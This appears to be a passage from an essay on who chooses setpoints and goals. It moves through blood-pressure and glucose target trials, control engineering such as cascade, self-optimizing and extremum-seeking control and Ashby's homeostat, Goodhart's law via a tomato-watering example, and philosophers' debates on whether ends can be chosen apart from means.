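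A lower blood-pressure target led to better outcomes in the SPRINT trial, which enrolled 9,361 people aged 50 or over who had a raised risk of heart disease but no diabetes or history of stroke. Doctors aimed for a systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) below 120 millimetres of mercury in one group and below 140 in the other. After a year, the averages were 121.4 and 136.2, and the patients were taking an average of 2.8 and 1.8 blood-pressure drugs, according to *Lipids, blood pressure and kidney update 2015*. The investigators stopped the trial early, after a median of 3.26 years, because the benefit was already clear. *Review of Blood Pressure Control in Vulnerable Older Adults* reports that the intensive group had a 25% lower rate of the main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events, and a 27% lower rate of death from any cause. The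 intensive group narrowly missed its target on average, as the tight group in NICE-SUGAR had, but unlike that group, it did better than the group with the looser target.

Few people could have predicted this with confidence from the earlier trials. *New Trends in the Diagnosis and Management of Hypertension* lists three trials in patients with kidney disease, published between 1994 and 2005, in which a lower blood-pressure target brought no additional benefit. It also lists the blood-pressure part of ACCORD, published in 2010, which used the same two targets as SPRINT in people with diabetes and found no reduction in cardiovascular events.

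*Evaluation of Optimal Diastolic Blood Pressure Range Among Adults* gives the size of the blood-pressure part of ACCORD as 4,733 patients, half the size of SPRINT. BPROAD, a Chinese trial reported in 2024, compared the same targets in more than 12,000 people with diabetes and found fewer cardiovascular events at the lower one. The ACCORD result may have occurred because the trial was too small, rather than because of anything special about diabetes, but nobody could have learned that from the blood-pressure readings.

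### Knowing which without knowing why

Each glucose target in intensive care had a physiological argument behind it. Before 2001, the argument for tolerating 160 to 200 mg/dl was that an injured body raises its glucose to feed tissues that can absorb it without insulin. By 2004, Van den Berghe had a detailed argument for staying below 110, which was that severe illness makes those tissues take in more glucose than they can safely handle. Both arguments were plausible. The NICE-SUGAR trial gave doctors a reason to prefer the higher target, but it didn't show which argument was right.

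Finfer and colleagues say they don't know why more patients died under tight glucose control. The cause could have been the lower glucose, the extra insulin, the episodes of hypoglycaemia, the trial's own methods, or something else. Patients in the tight-control group received about 50 units of insulin a day, compared with 17 in the other group, and slightly more of them received corticosteroids. The investigators describe such a trial as a test of a complex strategy, which may have large effects besides changing the variable it targets.

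Later analysis of the same patients linked hypoglycaemia to death, especially in patients whose glucose had fallen very low without any insulin. This suggests that very low glucose was sometimes a sign of dying and not its cause. High glucose is just as hard to interpret, because serious illness both raises glucose and kills people. Patients with high glucose can therefore die more often even if lowering it does no good. Doctors had known for years that these patients die more often, and many inferred that lowering their glucose would save them. Random assignment separates the effect of the target from the effect of illness, because the two groups start out about equally ill and differ only in the target.

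So a doctor can have good reason to choose a target of 180 over 108 without understanding the matter in the sense used here. She knows how patients did under those two targets, but she may not know what a third would do, or what would happen if the hospital changed how it feeds its patients. If somebody has already compared the values in similar patients, a count of the results can provide the knowledge needed for the second step.

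But the count of deaths is often not enough to choose a target. NICE-SUGAR did not test a target of 130, or settle whether some kinds of patient would do better under tight control. In the tight group, the odds of death were about 23% lower among patients with serious injuries and 17% higher among the others, but the data can't establish whether that difference is real. A doctor choosing a target for injured patients therefore has to make a prediction. The professional bodies that extended the first Leuven result from one surgical unit to intensive care in general were also making a prediction, and the results of the larger trial contradicted it.

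Comparing outcomes also requires many similar cases, results that arrive reasonably soon, and losses that people are willing to accept. In NICE-SUGAR, 78 more patients died in the tight group than in the conventional group, and in ACCORD, 54 more died in the group with the lower target. Nobody knew beforehand which group would do worse, and independent committees watched for harm, but finding out this way can still lead to many deaths. Someone with a single system and no second chance can't make such a comparison. The owner of one greenhouse and one irreplaceable bed of poppies can't heat half of them to 25 degrees to see what happens, so she has to predict the result. How accurately she predicts it depends on how well she understands poppies.

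Even when a trial is possible, someone has to choose which values to compare. Finfer and colleagues took their tight glucose range from earlier trials and their conventional one from surveys of practice in hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Canada. Neither came from a theory of the best glucose level. If the best target was one that no earlier trial or hospital had tried, researchers could not have found it from this comparison.

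### What the researchers counted

The investigators in all these trials assumed that death and disability are what matter. Finfer and colleagues made death from any cause within 90 days their main outcome. *Association of Estimated Pulse Wave Velocity With Survival* describes SPRINT's main outcome as a composite of heart attack and related heart emergencies, stroke, heart failure and death from cardiovascular causes. A composite like this gives a heart attack that the patient survives the same weight as a death, although most patients would weigh them differently.

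Choosing a target involves judging which outcomes matter, but this tends to go unnoticed when one target produces fewer deaths and little else differs, because few people object to counting deaths. The judgement is harder to miss in ACCORD, where the lower HbA1c target went with more deaths but also reduced small-vessel disease, which can cause people with diabetes to lose their sight or their kidneys. The 54 extra deaths amount to about one for every hundred patients in the intensive group over three and a half years. A man who has watched his mother go blind might accept that risk while someone with young children might not, even if they agreed about every number in the trial. The stakes were milder in SPRINT, but an 85-year-old patient who already takes nine pills a day may reasonably ask whether she wants another.

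Sometimes the objective changed while a trial was still running. In NICE-SUGAR, staff stopped following the assigned glucose target for 231 patients when the purpose of their care changed from keeping them alive to keeping them comfortable. Their glucose could be measured as accurately as before, but there was no longer any reason to aim for the target. In both groups, doctors had withheld or withdrawn potentially life-prolonging treatment from more than 90% of the patients who died. Usually this was because death was already close, but in more than a quarter of the deaths it was because they judged the treatment no longer appropriate. The number of deaths used to compare the two targets therefore depended in part on how much doctors, patients and families valued a few more days of life.

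## Loops that choose setpoints for other loops

Engineers have known since the 1920s how to make a machine search for its own best setpoint, and software in modern chemical plants routinely calculates the values that the controllers hold. According to the third step of the separation claim, people must choose the targets, as they did in all those medical trials. If machines can choose setpoints, that step looks false, and the advice to save human understanding for goals looks wrong.

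### Cascade control

In cascade control, the output of one controller is the setpoint of another. In a house with radiators, for example, a fast inner loop adjusts the gas to hold the water leaving the boiler at a set temperature. A slower outer loop measures the air temperature in the living room, and whenever the room is a degree too cold, it raises the setpoint for the water by, say, 5 degrees. The occupant chooses only the room temperature, such as 20°C, and the outer loop sets the water temperature, which might be 55°C, or 62°C when the weather gets colder.

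Engineers arrange loops this way so that the inner loop can correct disturbances before they affect the outer one. If the gas pressure drops, the water begins to cool within a minute or so, and the inner loop opens the valve long before the living room is cold enough for the outer loop to react. The inner loop has to be much faster than the outer one. Otherwise the outer loop acts again before its last change to the water temperature has affected the room, and it overcorrects like the bather with the slow shower.

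The water's setpoint is just an input to the outer loop, like the valve opening in the earlier worked example, so choosing it also requires knowing only the direction of its effect and a rough bound on the effect's size. The second step of the separation claim is therefore too broad. Someone can choose 62°C over 55°C for the water without predicting what each would do, as long as a thermometer in the living room shows the result and a wrong choice does little harm in the meantime.

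### The layers of a chemical plant

Large plants that run continuously usually have two layers, which *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. The lower layer consists of ordinary controllers. The upper layer, real-time optimization, is software that solves the problem

$$\min_u J(u, d)$$

Here $J$ is the cost of running the plant, $u$ the adjustable inputs and $d$ the disturbances. The solution must stay within the plant's limits, such as a maximum pressure. The software uses a model of the plant to find the cheapest way of running it, then passes the corresponding temperatures, flows and so on down to the controllers as setpoints. When the raw material changes or steam becomes more expensive, it solves the problem again and updates the setpoints.

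Unlike the outer loop in the house, the optimizer has a model that predicts the effect of operating conditions nobody has tried. It can therefore do the heating engineer's part of the decision, which was to forecast the bill. What warmth is worth to the old woman corresponds to the prices in $J$, which are inputs to the optimizer.

### Holding the right variable constant

Solving the whole problem repeatedly takes a detailed model, and many systems don't have one. Skogestad (2004), in *Near-optimal operation by self-optimizing control*, proposes a simpler method, which is to find a variable whose best value hardly changes when disturbances occur, and hold it constant. To judge a candidate, he compares the cost it leads to with the lowest cost possible under the same disturbance:

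$$L = J(u, d) - J_{\text{opt}}(d)$$

He calls it self-optimizing control when the loss $L$ stays acceptable with constant setpoints. One of his examples is a marathon runner who wants the shortest time. Holding a constant speed is a poor choice on a hilly course, and staying level with the leader fails if the runner can't keep up. Holding a constant heart rate works better, because the runner automatically slows down uphill.

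Skogestad also works through a petrol blend, which shows how much depends on the choice of variable. A refinery has to make 1 kilogram of petrol per second, with an octane number of at least 98, from several streams with different prices. Stream 3 is cheap, and its octane number is normally 95 but can rise to 97. Controllers keep the total flow and the final octane number where they should be, which leaves one free choice. At an octane number of 95, the cheapest recipe uses 0.26 kg/s of stream 1 and 0.196 of stream 2. When stream 3 improves to 97, the lowest possible cost falls to \$0.126 per kilogram. The candidates then perform as follows:

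| Variable held constant | Loss when stream 3 rises from 95 to 97 octane |
|---|---|
| Stream 1, at 0.26 kg/s | \$0.00036 per kilogram |
| Stream 2, at 0.196 kg/s | No possible blend meets the requirements |
| Stream 1 minus 0.496 times stream 2, at about 0.163 | None |

With the combination in the last row, the controllers reach the new cheapest recipe without measuring stream 3 or doing any optimization. *Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, there are combinations that make constant setpoints fully optimal once the plant has settled.

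But engineers first have to find the combination. Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala (2017) point out that "self-optimizing" describes how engineers design the control structure, not a property of the controller. The design usually requires a model or a good deal of trial and error, and engineers must decide in advance which disturbances to allow for. Skogestad (2010) notes that self-optimizing control doesn't correct for unexpected disturbances, and adds a slower optimizing layer above it to handle them.

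Prices are a more basic limit. Suppose the price of stream 2 rises from 20 to 21 cents a kilogram. The best setpoint for the combination rises from about 0.163 to 0.187, but the flows and octane numbers are unchanged, so the controllers keep holding 0.163. As Skogestad says, no choice of controlled variable will correct itself for a change in prices. Someone has to enter the new prices or connect the system to a source of them. Prices express what the refinery's owners care about, which, as with the two greenhouses, can't be learned from the plant's own readings.

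### Extremum seeking

On his web page *Work on self-optimizing control*, Skogestad names the slope of the cost as an ideal variable to hold constant, meaning how much the cost changes per unit change in the input. The slope is zero at the best operating point, so its setpoint is always zero and nobody has to work it out. But few plants have an instrument that measures this slope.

Extremum seeking finds the slope by experiment. The controller nudges a setpoint a little each way, measures the objective each time and moves uphill. Suppose a grower has a controller that can keep the soil under her tomatoes at any wetness $r$ on a scale from 0 to 15. Her takings, in dollars a day, are

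$$J(r) = 100 - (r - 7)^2$$

She doesn't know this formula, and it isn't programmed into the controller. The controller starts at a wetness of 4 and tests 3.5 and 4.5. The takings are $87.75 at 3.5 and $93.75 at 4.5, a slope of $6 per unit of wetness. The controller raises the setting by 0.25 times this slope, or 1.5, and repeats the process from 5.5.

| Setpoint | Takings 0.5 below | Takings 0.5 above | Slope | Next setpoint |
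|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.75 | 93.75 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 5.5 | 96.00 | 99.00 | 3 | 6.25 |
| 6.25 | 98.44 | 99.94 | 1.5 | 6.625 |

Each step halves the distance to the best value, 7, just as each step in the simple valve loop halved the error. If a hot summer moves the best value to 8, the controller will follow it.

Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, describes the continuous version, in which the controller adds a small wave, $a \sin \omega t$, to its current setpoint $\hat r$. Below the peak, the objective rises and falls in step with the wave, and above the peak it falls when the wave rises. For a small wave,

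$$J \approx J(\hat r) + J'(\hat r)\, a \sin \omega t$$

where $J'(\hat r)$ is the slope. The controller multiplies the measured $J$ by $(2/a)\sin \omega t$ and averages the product over whole cycles. The first term averages to zero. In the second, $\sin^2 \omega t$ averages to one half, which leaves $J'(\hat r)$.

The French engineer Maurice Leblanc proposed a scheme of this kind for electric railways in 1922. For decades engineers used variants without a theory of when they would work. In 2000 Miroslav Krstic and Hsin-Hsiung Wang proved that, under stated conditions, the setpoint converges to a region around the optimum, which the designer can make as small as desired by adjusting the probing.

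The controller has no understanding of tomatoes in the sense used here, since it couldn't predict the takings at a wetness of 12. It finds by trial the setpoint that a forecaster would find with a model. The NICE-SUGAR trial was much like a single step of this search. It compared deaths under two glucose targets and found fewer under the higher one.

Probing can be slow, though, because the controller has to wait for the objective to respond before making its next move, and tomatoes take weeks to respond to a change in watering. Oliveira discusses a 1958 article whose author expected the method to be impractically slow for systems with many adjustable parameters and several delays, and thought controllers would need increasingly accurate models instead. Oliveira thinks things turned out differently, because industry still uses extremum seeking and researchers have since extended it to long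 delays. But the method he presents still needs some modelling, since the designer must know the length of the delay and the controller has to estimate how sharply the hill curves to predict where its earlier moves will lead.

Local search can also stop at the wrong peak. A second grower's takings might peak at \$60 at a wetness of 3, where the tomatoes are small and sweet, and at \$100 at a wetness of 9, with a dip at 5. If the controller starts at 4 with the same small probes, it will settle near 3. The slope there is zero, as it would be at 9, so the controller's measurements don't indicate that a higher peak exists. Wider probes might reveal it, but some tomatoes would be badly watered in the process.

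### The homeostat

Extremum seeking adjusts the setpoint by one fixed rule. In the 1940s Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could change its own wiring. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet whose position affected the currents in the other units and, through them, the current in its own. With some wirings, the magnets returned to the centre after a push, but with others they swung further and further away.

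Ashby used the term essential variables for quantities that must stay within limits if a system is to survive, such as an animal's body temperature. In the homeostat, these were the positions of the magnets. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moved a stepping switch to its next position, which changed some of the connections to values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept moving until the magnet stayed within its limits. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 possible wirings. One feedback loop moved the magnets, and a second rewired the first whenever a magnet swung too far. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* identifies this double feedback as the machine's innovation.

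The machine did what Ashby said it would. When he reversed a connection so that a unit drove its own magnet away from the centre, the first new switch position happened to restore stability. After he reversed it again, the switch had to try four. A reversed connection is the same fault that made the errors in the valve loop run 8, 12, 18, 27, and the homeostat corrected it without anyone telling it which way its actions worked. Ashby drew a comparison with an autopilot whose ailerons have been connected backwards. An ordinary autopilot would deepen every roll until the end, while a homeostat would try other connections until one levelled the wings. (The aeroplane would have to stay in the air long enough.)

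The evidence that animals adapt in this way is much weaker. Ashby relied mainly on resemblances, such as a rat on an electrified floor that jumps and bites at random until it hits the pedal that stops the shocks. He admitted that he had almost no direct evidence for the sudden internal changes his theory required. Random search is also slow in a large system. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle put a simulated homeostat into a simulated robot and found that adding units made the search take longer.

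### Powers's hierarchy

The American theorist William Powers explained human behaviour as a kind of cascade control. In his perceptual control theory, people act to keep their perceptions close to reference values, and the output of each level is the reference value for the level below. *The Take Control Course*, which bases a form of group therapy on the theory, gives the example of someone who wants to be successful. That goal sets the lower goal of meeting deadlines at work, which sets the goal of staying late to finish a project, and so on down to hand movements. According to *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, Powers departed from earlier cybernetics mainly by applying feedback to all behaviour and placing the source of the reference values inside the organism.

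The best evidence concerns single loops. Researchers ask people to keep a cursor on a moving target, then fit a model of a control loop to each person's movements. Most models assume that everybody aims for zero distance between the two, as the instructions say. In Powers's model, the reference value can vary from person to person, and *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* reports that the fitted value is often not zero. People seem to set slightly different goals for themselves even in a task this simple. However, an extra adjustable number always helps a model fit the movements used to tune it, so the fairer test is whether the model also predicts new movements.

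Evidence for the hierarchy is less specific. *The Take Control Course* cites reviews of brain imaging and computer models which conclude that the brain organizes complex movements in levels, and that the higher levels are more stable or last longer. This fits Powers's theory but also other theories with levels, and only in his is each level's output the reference for the level below. Studies of movement also don't show that wanting to be successful sets a reference for staying late the way an outer loop sets the target temperature of boiler water.

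### Every outer loop needs an objective

Even if Powers was right about all the levels, something has to set the reference at the top. The grower has the same problem. Her controller chooses the wetness that maximizes takings, but selling that many tomatoes might mean spending every Saturday at the market, and she would rather have some Saturdays free. The controller can't take this into account, because $J$ contains only takings. She could add free Saturdays to $J$, valued at, say, \$80 each. If she isn't sure about the \$80, she could add another loop that adjusts it to maximize her score on a weekly questionnaire about how satisfied she is. But the questionnaire score would then be the objective, and somebody would still have to choose the questions.

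Each added loop chooses a setpoint that a person would otherwise have to choose, but it needs an objective of its own. The top loop's objective has to come from outside the stack. Arranging the loops in a circle, so that each one sets another's objective, wouldn't solve this, because even if the setpoints settled, there would be no reason to think they had settled at good values.

In practice the regress stops somewhere, and one possible place is evolved needs. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* says that, according to perceptual control theory, any adaptive system tries to control quantities essential to its existence and survival. Skogestad likewise assumes that natural selection has given cells self-optimizing strategies, and suggests that biologists could identify the controlled variables and then try to work out what nature has been minimizing. Nobody has to decide that human blood should be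 at about 37°C. But survival leaves most decisions open, since the old woman in the back bedroom would live through the winter at 62 degrees or at 68. People also override their needs, as hunger strikers do. Natural selection may explain why a person has a need, but that doesn't settle whether she should always meet it.

A designer can also fix the top objective, as Ashby did when he set the relays to close at 45 degrees. The objective is then definite, and people can look it up. But it suits the circumstances the designer had in mind, and the engineer who wrote the greenhouse software doesn't know about the grower's Saturdays.

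Institutions can choose objectives for many people at once and change them later. Skogestad's example is a central bank that adjusts its interest rate to keep inflation near 2.5%, as a way to make the country wealthier. But a bank like this generally gets its task from a law, and the legislature that passed the law answers to voters. Institutions often pass the choice of objective to other people, which may be right, but those people still have to decide what the objective should be.

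The last candidate is a person's judgement. The grower can simply decide that two free Saturdays a month matter more to her than the money. She needs no further loop in order to decide, and she can take account of things that no instrument measures. She can also decide badly, change her mind every week or have no idea how much money she is giving up. (Whether such a decision has to rest on a final end is a question for philosophers.)

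Judgement seems the best of the four, mainly because it is still needed after any of the other three. Even when the grower knows that her software's objective came from an engineer, or that her appetite came from natural selection, she can still ask whether it is a good objective for her now. But the regress proves only that a stack of loops can't supply its own top objective, not that the judge has to be human. A machine might learn to predict the grower's decisions well enough that she rarely needed to correct it, though her decisions would still determine whether its predictions were right.

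### When the measure is a stand-in

Takings are at least something that the grower wants. Suppose that counting them is a nuisance, and she connects the controller to a scale that weighs the crop. Wetter soil makes heavier tomatoes but also more watery ones that sell for less. Say that the weight in kilograms is

$$M(r) = J(r) + 4r$$

The controller probes and climbs as before, with the same step size, but now it climbs $M$.

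| Wetness | Weight, which the controller measures | Takings, which the grower wants |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 107.0 | 91.0 |
| 6.5 | 125.8 | 99.8 |
| 7.75 | 130.4 | 99.4 |
| 8.375 | 131.6 | 98.1 |
| 9 (where it settles) | 132.0 | 96.0 |

The weight improves at every step, but the takings improve only at the first and then decline. If the grower had checked the scheme after the first step, she would have found that weight was an excellent guide to takings, because the two rise together up to a wetness of 7. The controller then moved beyond 7, where takings fall as weight rises. She loses only \$4 a day here, but if each unit of wetness added 12 kilograms instead of 4, the controller would settle at 13 and her takings would be \$64, below the \$91 she started with.

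The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The usual paraphrase of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the greenhouse, the search alone is enough to make the measure a poor guide to what it stands for, even though nobody cheats. People can also distort the measure themselves, since pickers whose pay depends on weight may start leaving the stalks on.

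Evolved needs also work through proxies. Pain, for example, is usually a good proxy for injury. Ashby described a seven-year-old girl who had never been able to feel pain. More than once, her mother smelled burning and found her leaning on the stove.

Self-optimizing control deliberately relies on stand-ins. A marathon runner, for example, controls her heart rate although she cares about her time. Holding a stand-in at a value that has gone with good results is less dangerous than pushing it as high or as low as possible. A runner who tried to maximize her heart rate would not reach the finish. Skogestad makes the same point about company performance indicators, such as accidents or employees per unit produced. He argues that making these as small as possible would mean overspending, and that managers usually find a sensible value by looking at successful competitors. Even a stand-in held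 constant can fail when its link with the objective changes. A slight fever raises a runner's pulse at every speed, so keeping to her usual heart rate will make her run too slowly.

### Which setpoints people can hand over

People can safely let a controller choose a setpoint when something measures the result that matters, the measurement arrives soon enough, and mistakes do little harm. Boiler water temperature meets all three conditions. So do most setpoints in a chemical plant, as long as the prices and limits in the optimizer remain correct. Soil wetness meets them if the controller has data on the grower's takings and a few weeks of poor tomatoes won't ruin her. She can also reduce the risk by forbidding any wetness above 8. A glucose target for intensive care is harder to leave to a controller. A machine could compare two targets and count the deaths, but it would be experimenting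 on patients, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable and how to weigh a death against a stroke.

The third step of the separation claim requires people to have the knowledge as well as make the judgement. The knowledge requirement is too strong, because a machine can forecast the results of different setpoints or find them out by trying. People still have to supply the top-level objective, including what a Saturday is worth, and say which experiments the machine must not run.

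They also have to choose a measure, which brings back some of the need to understand the system. The grower would have to know what water does to a tomato to foresee that a controller connected to a scale would produce heavy, watery ones. If she doesn't know this, she can still discover the problem by tasting the crop or counting the money, but only if she keeps checking something other than the number the controller is improving.

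## Whether ends can be chosen apart from means

The tomato grower could decide that two free Saturdays a month mattered more to her than the money, but she might not be able to decide this well without knowing roughly how much money was at stake. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about whether people can settle their ends before looking into the means, and the separation claim depends on the answer. If they can, choosing ends takes self-knowledge and very little understanding of the system, but if they have to settle both together, whoever chooses the ends needs to understand a good deal about it.

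### How clean should a river be?

Suppose a town discharges its treated sewage into a river that turns green every summer. Phosphorus in the sewage feeds algae, and when the algae die and rot, they use up oxygen that the fish need. At a public meeting, everybody agrees that the river should be clean, and they don't need to know any hydrology to want that.

But the council has to give the manager of the sewage works a number, which is the most phosphorus that the river below the works may contain. In a normal summer, the river brings down 900 litres of water a second with 0.05 milligrams of phosphorus in each litre, mostly from farms. The works adds 100 litres a second containing $c$ milligrams per litre. Once the two have mixed, the river contains

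$$\frac{900 \times 0.05 + 100\,c}{1000} = 0.045 + 0.1\,c$$

At present $c$ is 5, so the river is at 0.545. The town's engineers offer the council three limits:

| Limit in the river (mg/l) | What the works may discharge (mg/l) | Extra cost per household per year | A typical summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.55 | $15 | Green by August, no trout |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | $60 | Clear in most years, some trout |
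| 0.06 | 0.15 | $240 | Clear, with trout throughout |

These costs and results are invented, but the way each further reduction costs more than the last is realistic. A limit of 0.04 would be impossible to meet, because the water from upstream would bring the river to 0.045 even if the works discharged no phosphorus. None of the three limits would make the river safe for swimming, because swimmers get ill from bacteria, not phosphorus. The works could kill the bacteria with chlorine, but chlorine can poison trout.

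### Ends first

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes the end for granted and works backwards from it, as if analysing a construction in geometry, until he reaches something he can do now. If a step turns out to be impossible, such as raising money he can't get, he abandons the search. People can wish for things beyond anyone's power, such as immortality, but they choose only what they think their own efforts could bring about.

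This describes the manager of the sewage works well. He starts from 0.10 in the river, works back to 0.55 at the outfall, and from there to a daily dose of iron salts. It doesn't describe the council, because nobody has given it an end as definite as 0.10.

Elsewhere in the book, Aristotle gives thought a larger part in choosing ends. He defines practical wisdom as the ability to deliberate well about the good life in general, not just about health or strength, and gives the Athenian statesman Pericles as an example. He also holds that a good choice needs both true reasoning and right desire, and a clever engineer working for a corrupt council would have only the reasoning.

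The Scottish philosopher David Hume separated the two more sharply. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He says reason only compares ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects, and neither can move anybody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and nobody cares that one thing causes another if he is indifferent to both. Since reason can't produce an impulse, it can't oppose one either. A passion also can't be false, any more than thirst can, because it doesn't represent anything.

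Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases: when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, and when a person chooses means that won't achieve his end. Even then, he says, the judgement is at fault, rather than the passion. He might long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but the longing stops as soon as someone convinces him that it doesn't.

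Many wants people bring to a public meeting are like Hume's longing for the fruit. A father wants the river to be clear because he thinks clear water is safe for his children. When a nurse tells him that clear water can carry dangerous bacteria, he cares less about clarity and starts asking about bacteria. He still wants his children to be safe, but he would now ask the council for something different. Hume's argument therefore supports the separation claim less than it seems to, because it applies only to wants that don't depend on beliefs about causes, and a council rarely votes on those directly.

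In *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy*, first published in 1904, the German sociologist Max Weber argues that science can help a good deal in choosing ends. It can establish whether the available means would achieve an end, and so whether pursuing that end makes sense in present conditions. It can predict side effects, so people can see what they would sacrifice for the end. It can also test whether someone's ends are consistent and bring out the ultimate standards behind them. But science can't do the final weighing, which each person has to do according to conscience and a personal view of the world.

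The engineers' table gives the council the kind of help Weber had in mind, but it doesn't determine which row the council should choose. Taking the middle row wouldn't be neutral either, since in Weber's view a middle course is no truer scientifically than the most extreme one. He thought that a sound analysis of what an ideal implies, and what people must give up to pursue it, should convince even a reader from another culture who rejects the ideal.

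Weber separates two kinds of question here, but he doesn't assign them to different times or different people. He says that anyone who acts responsibly must weigh a goal against the side effects of reaching it. He also denies that arguments about social policy start from settled ends. People may seem to agree on the goals of factory inspection or poor relief, but the agreement disappears as the questions become more general. Hammersley (2017) reports that sociologists now widely reject Weber's proposal that social science should be value neutral. He thinks this is largely because they misunderstand it, and he defends it as mostly sound. The proposal does seem sound for the river, where an engineer who said that science required 0.10 would be presenting his own preference as a finding.

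The American social scientist Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, gave Hume's view a modern form. In a passage quoted in *Simon and Knight* (Spender 2024), he says that reasoning can begin only from premises, which must include values to achieve as well as facts about the world. Smus, in a review of one of Simon's books, quotes his description of reason as "wholly instrumental", meaning that at best we can use it to work out how to get somewhere, never where to go. Anderson (2014), in *The Place of Principles in Policy Analysis*, writes that most theories of rational policy treat values as the policy maker's preferences and leave the choice of standards outside rationality. The proposal that people should vote on values and use markets to judge policies depends on much the same division.

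Simon didn't always keep to this order. *Herbert Simon*, a chapter about his life and work, quotes his 1991 autobiography, where he compares human choice to finding a way through a maze. He writes that our goals are often vague and "do not guide the search so much as emerge from it". In *The Sciences of the Artificial* he gives the example of an oil painter whose aim changes as she works, because each new spot of colour suggests what to do next. The two views are compatible, since reason may need some value to begin with even if that value changes along the way. If it does change, a painter who had to state her final aim before starting would state the wrong one.

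### Ends that change with the means

The American philosopher John Dewey made this kind of change central to his *Theory of Valuation* (1939). He thought that a desire forms when something is wrong, and that the person's aim, which he called an end-in-view, is a plan for putting it right. People judge such a plan partly by what it would take to carry it out, so they revise their ends as they learn about the means. The result then becomes a means or an obstacle to whatever they want next.

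Dewey illustrates this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners burn their fingers touching the pigs, lick their fingers and like the taste. From then on, whenever they want pork, they shut pigs in a house and set fire to it. Dewey says this would not be absurd if the value of an end had nothing to do with the value of the means.

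A follower of Hume has a good reply, that the pork-eaters also want somewhere to live, so they are making a bad trade between two things they want. We can say this without supposing that roast pork has become less desirable. But the reply still requires them to know what they give up for the pork. On either account, the council can't sensibly choose a row of the table without seeing the cost column.

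Dewey also claims that learning about the means can change what people want, as well as what they are willing to pay for it. Suppose a woman at the meeting has been demanding trout. When she sees the figure of $240, she realizes that she really misses having somewhere to take her grandchildren on a hot day, and that a footpath and some shade would do. Hume could say that she had been wrong about what would please her, so the example doesn't settle the argument between him and Dewey. It does show that she couldn't have given the council her considered answer before she saw the table.

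### Comparing what is on offer

By the 1960s, planners were trying to make their goals explicit. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, trace the effort to Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, who in 1960 urged analysts to examine their objectives as critically and professionally as their models. Rittel and Webber see a weakness where setting goals, defining the problem and deciding what is fair meet. These issues also meet in the river example. If the problem is the sewage works, the goal is a limit at the outfall and the townspeople pay. If it is fertilizer running off the fields, the goal concerns farming and the farmers pay. So the town can't finish choosing its goal until it has some idea of where the phosphorus comes from.

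The political scientist Charles Lindblom had already argued, in his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, that officials can't choose their values first and their policies afterwards. His summary of how officials work in practice, reprinted in *Successive Limited Comparisons (Branch)* (2012), begins with the point that choosing goals and analysing the action needed are closely intertwined. In one of his examples, an official who has to move tenants out of condemned buildings wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants decent homes and avoid trouble with their new neighbours. Ranking these aims wouldn't help him much, because he needs to know how much extra delay is worth accepting for a given improvement in the homes, and that depends on how long the delay already is and how bad the homes are. So he compares a few practicable plans and works out what he values by choosing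 among them.

A councillor who ranks the river above money is in the same position, because she can't tell from that ranking whether to spend $60 or $240. But she can compare the rows two at a time. Going from 0.20 to 0.10 costs $45 more and clears the water in most summers. Going from 0.10 to 0.06 costs another $180 and brings more trout. If she accepts the first step and refuses the second, she learns something about how much she values trout that she probably couldn't have learned by introspection.

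Agreement on a policy also doesn't require agreement on its purpose. Lindblom mentions a suggestion that American liberals supported extending old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare state, while conservatives supported it to weaken union demands for private pensions. In the town, an angler and an estate agent might both vote for 0.10 for different reasons. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, points out that one official may want a tax cut for its own sake and another only as a means to full employment. Requiring them to agree on whether the cut is an end or a means would make the decision harder and might endanger political stability.

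Lindblom argues that elections don't supply the missing objectives. If the town's new mayor promised a cleaner river and free parking, she can't tell which promise won her the votes. Most of the choices she will face never came up in the campaign. Even people who believe in majority rule disagree about how much extra weight to give a minority with strong feelings, such as the anglers.

Lindblom's method has a serious drawback, which he acknowledged. An official who compares only a few small changes neglects important outcomes, alternatives and values. A council that considers only adjustments to its sewage works may never think of paying the farmers upstream to use less fertilizer, even if that would clean the river for half the money. It could end up like the grower's controller that settled on the lower of two peaks. *Incrementalism* (2015), a later assessment of Lindblom's work, concludes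 that his criticism of the conventional method still holds. It is more critical of the 1959 article's influence, calling it "a spent intellectual force".

### Working out what a vague end means

The title of the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's 1962 paper, *Deliberation Is of Ends*, reverses Aristotle's remark. Kolnai argued that choosing between means usually involves weighing the other ends they would help or harm. Suppose the town decides to make the river safe for swimmers. It can kill the bacteria with chlorine or with ultraviolet light, which costs more but spares the trout. To choose the equipment, councillors have to decide how much the trout are worth. Even doctors, Aristotle's own example, sometimes deliberate about whether to heal. In the NICE-SUGAR trial, for instance, the aim of some patients' care changed from survival to comfort.

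The British philosopher David Wiggins thought Aristotle had been misread. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), he pointed out that the Greek phrase usually translated as "means" refers more loosely to things that are "toward" an end. These can include what the end would consist of, as well as what would cause it. Someone who wants an interesting holiday has to work out what would count as one before working out how to arrange it. The people at the meeting who wanted a clean river likewise had to work out what would count as clean, and then how to achieve it.

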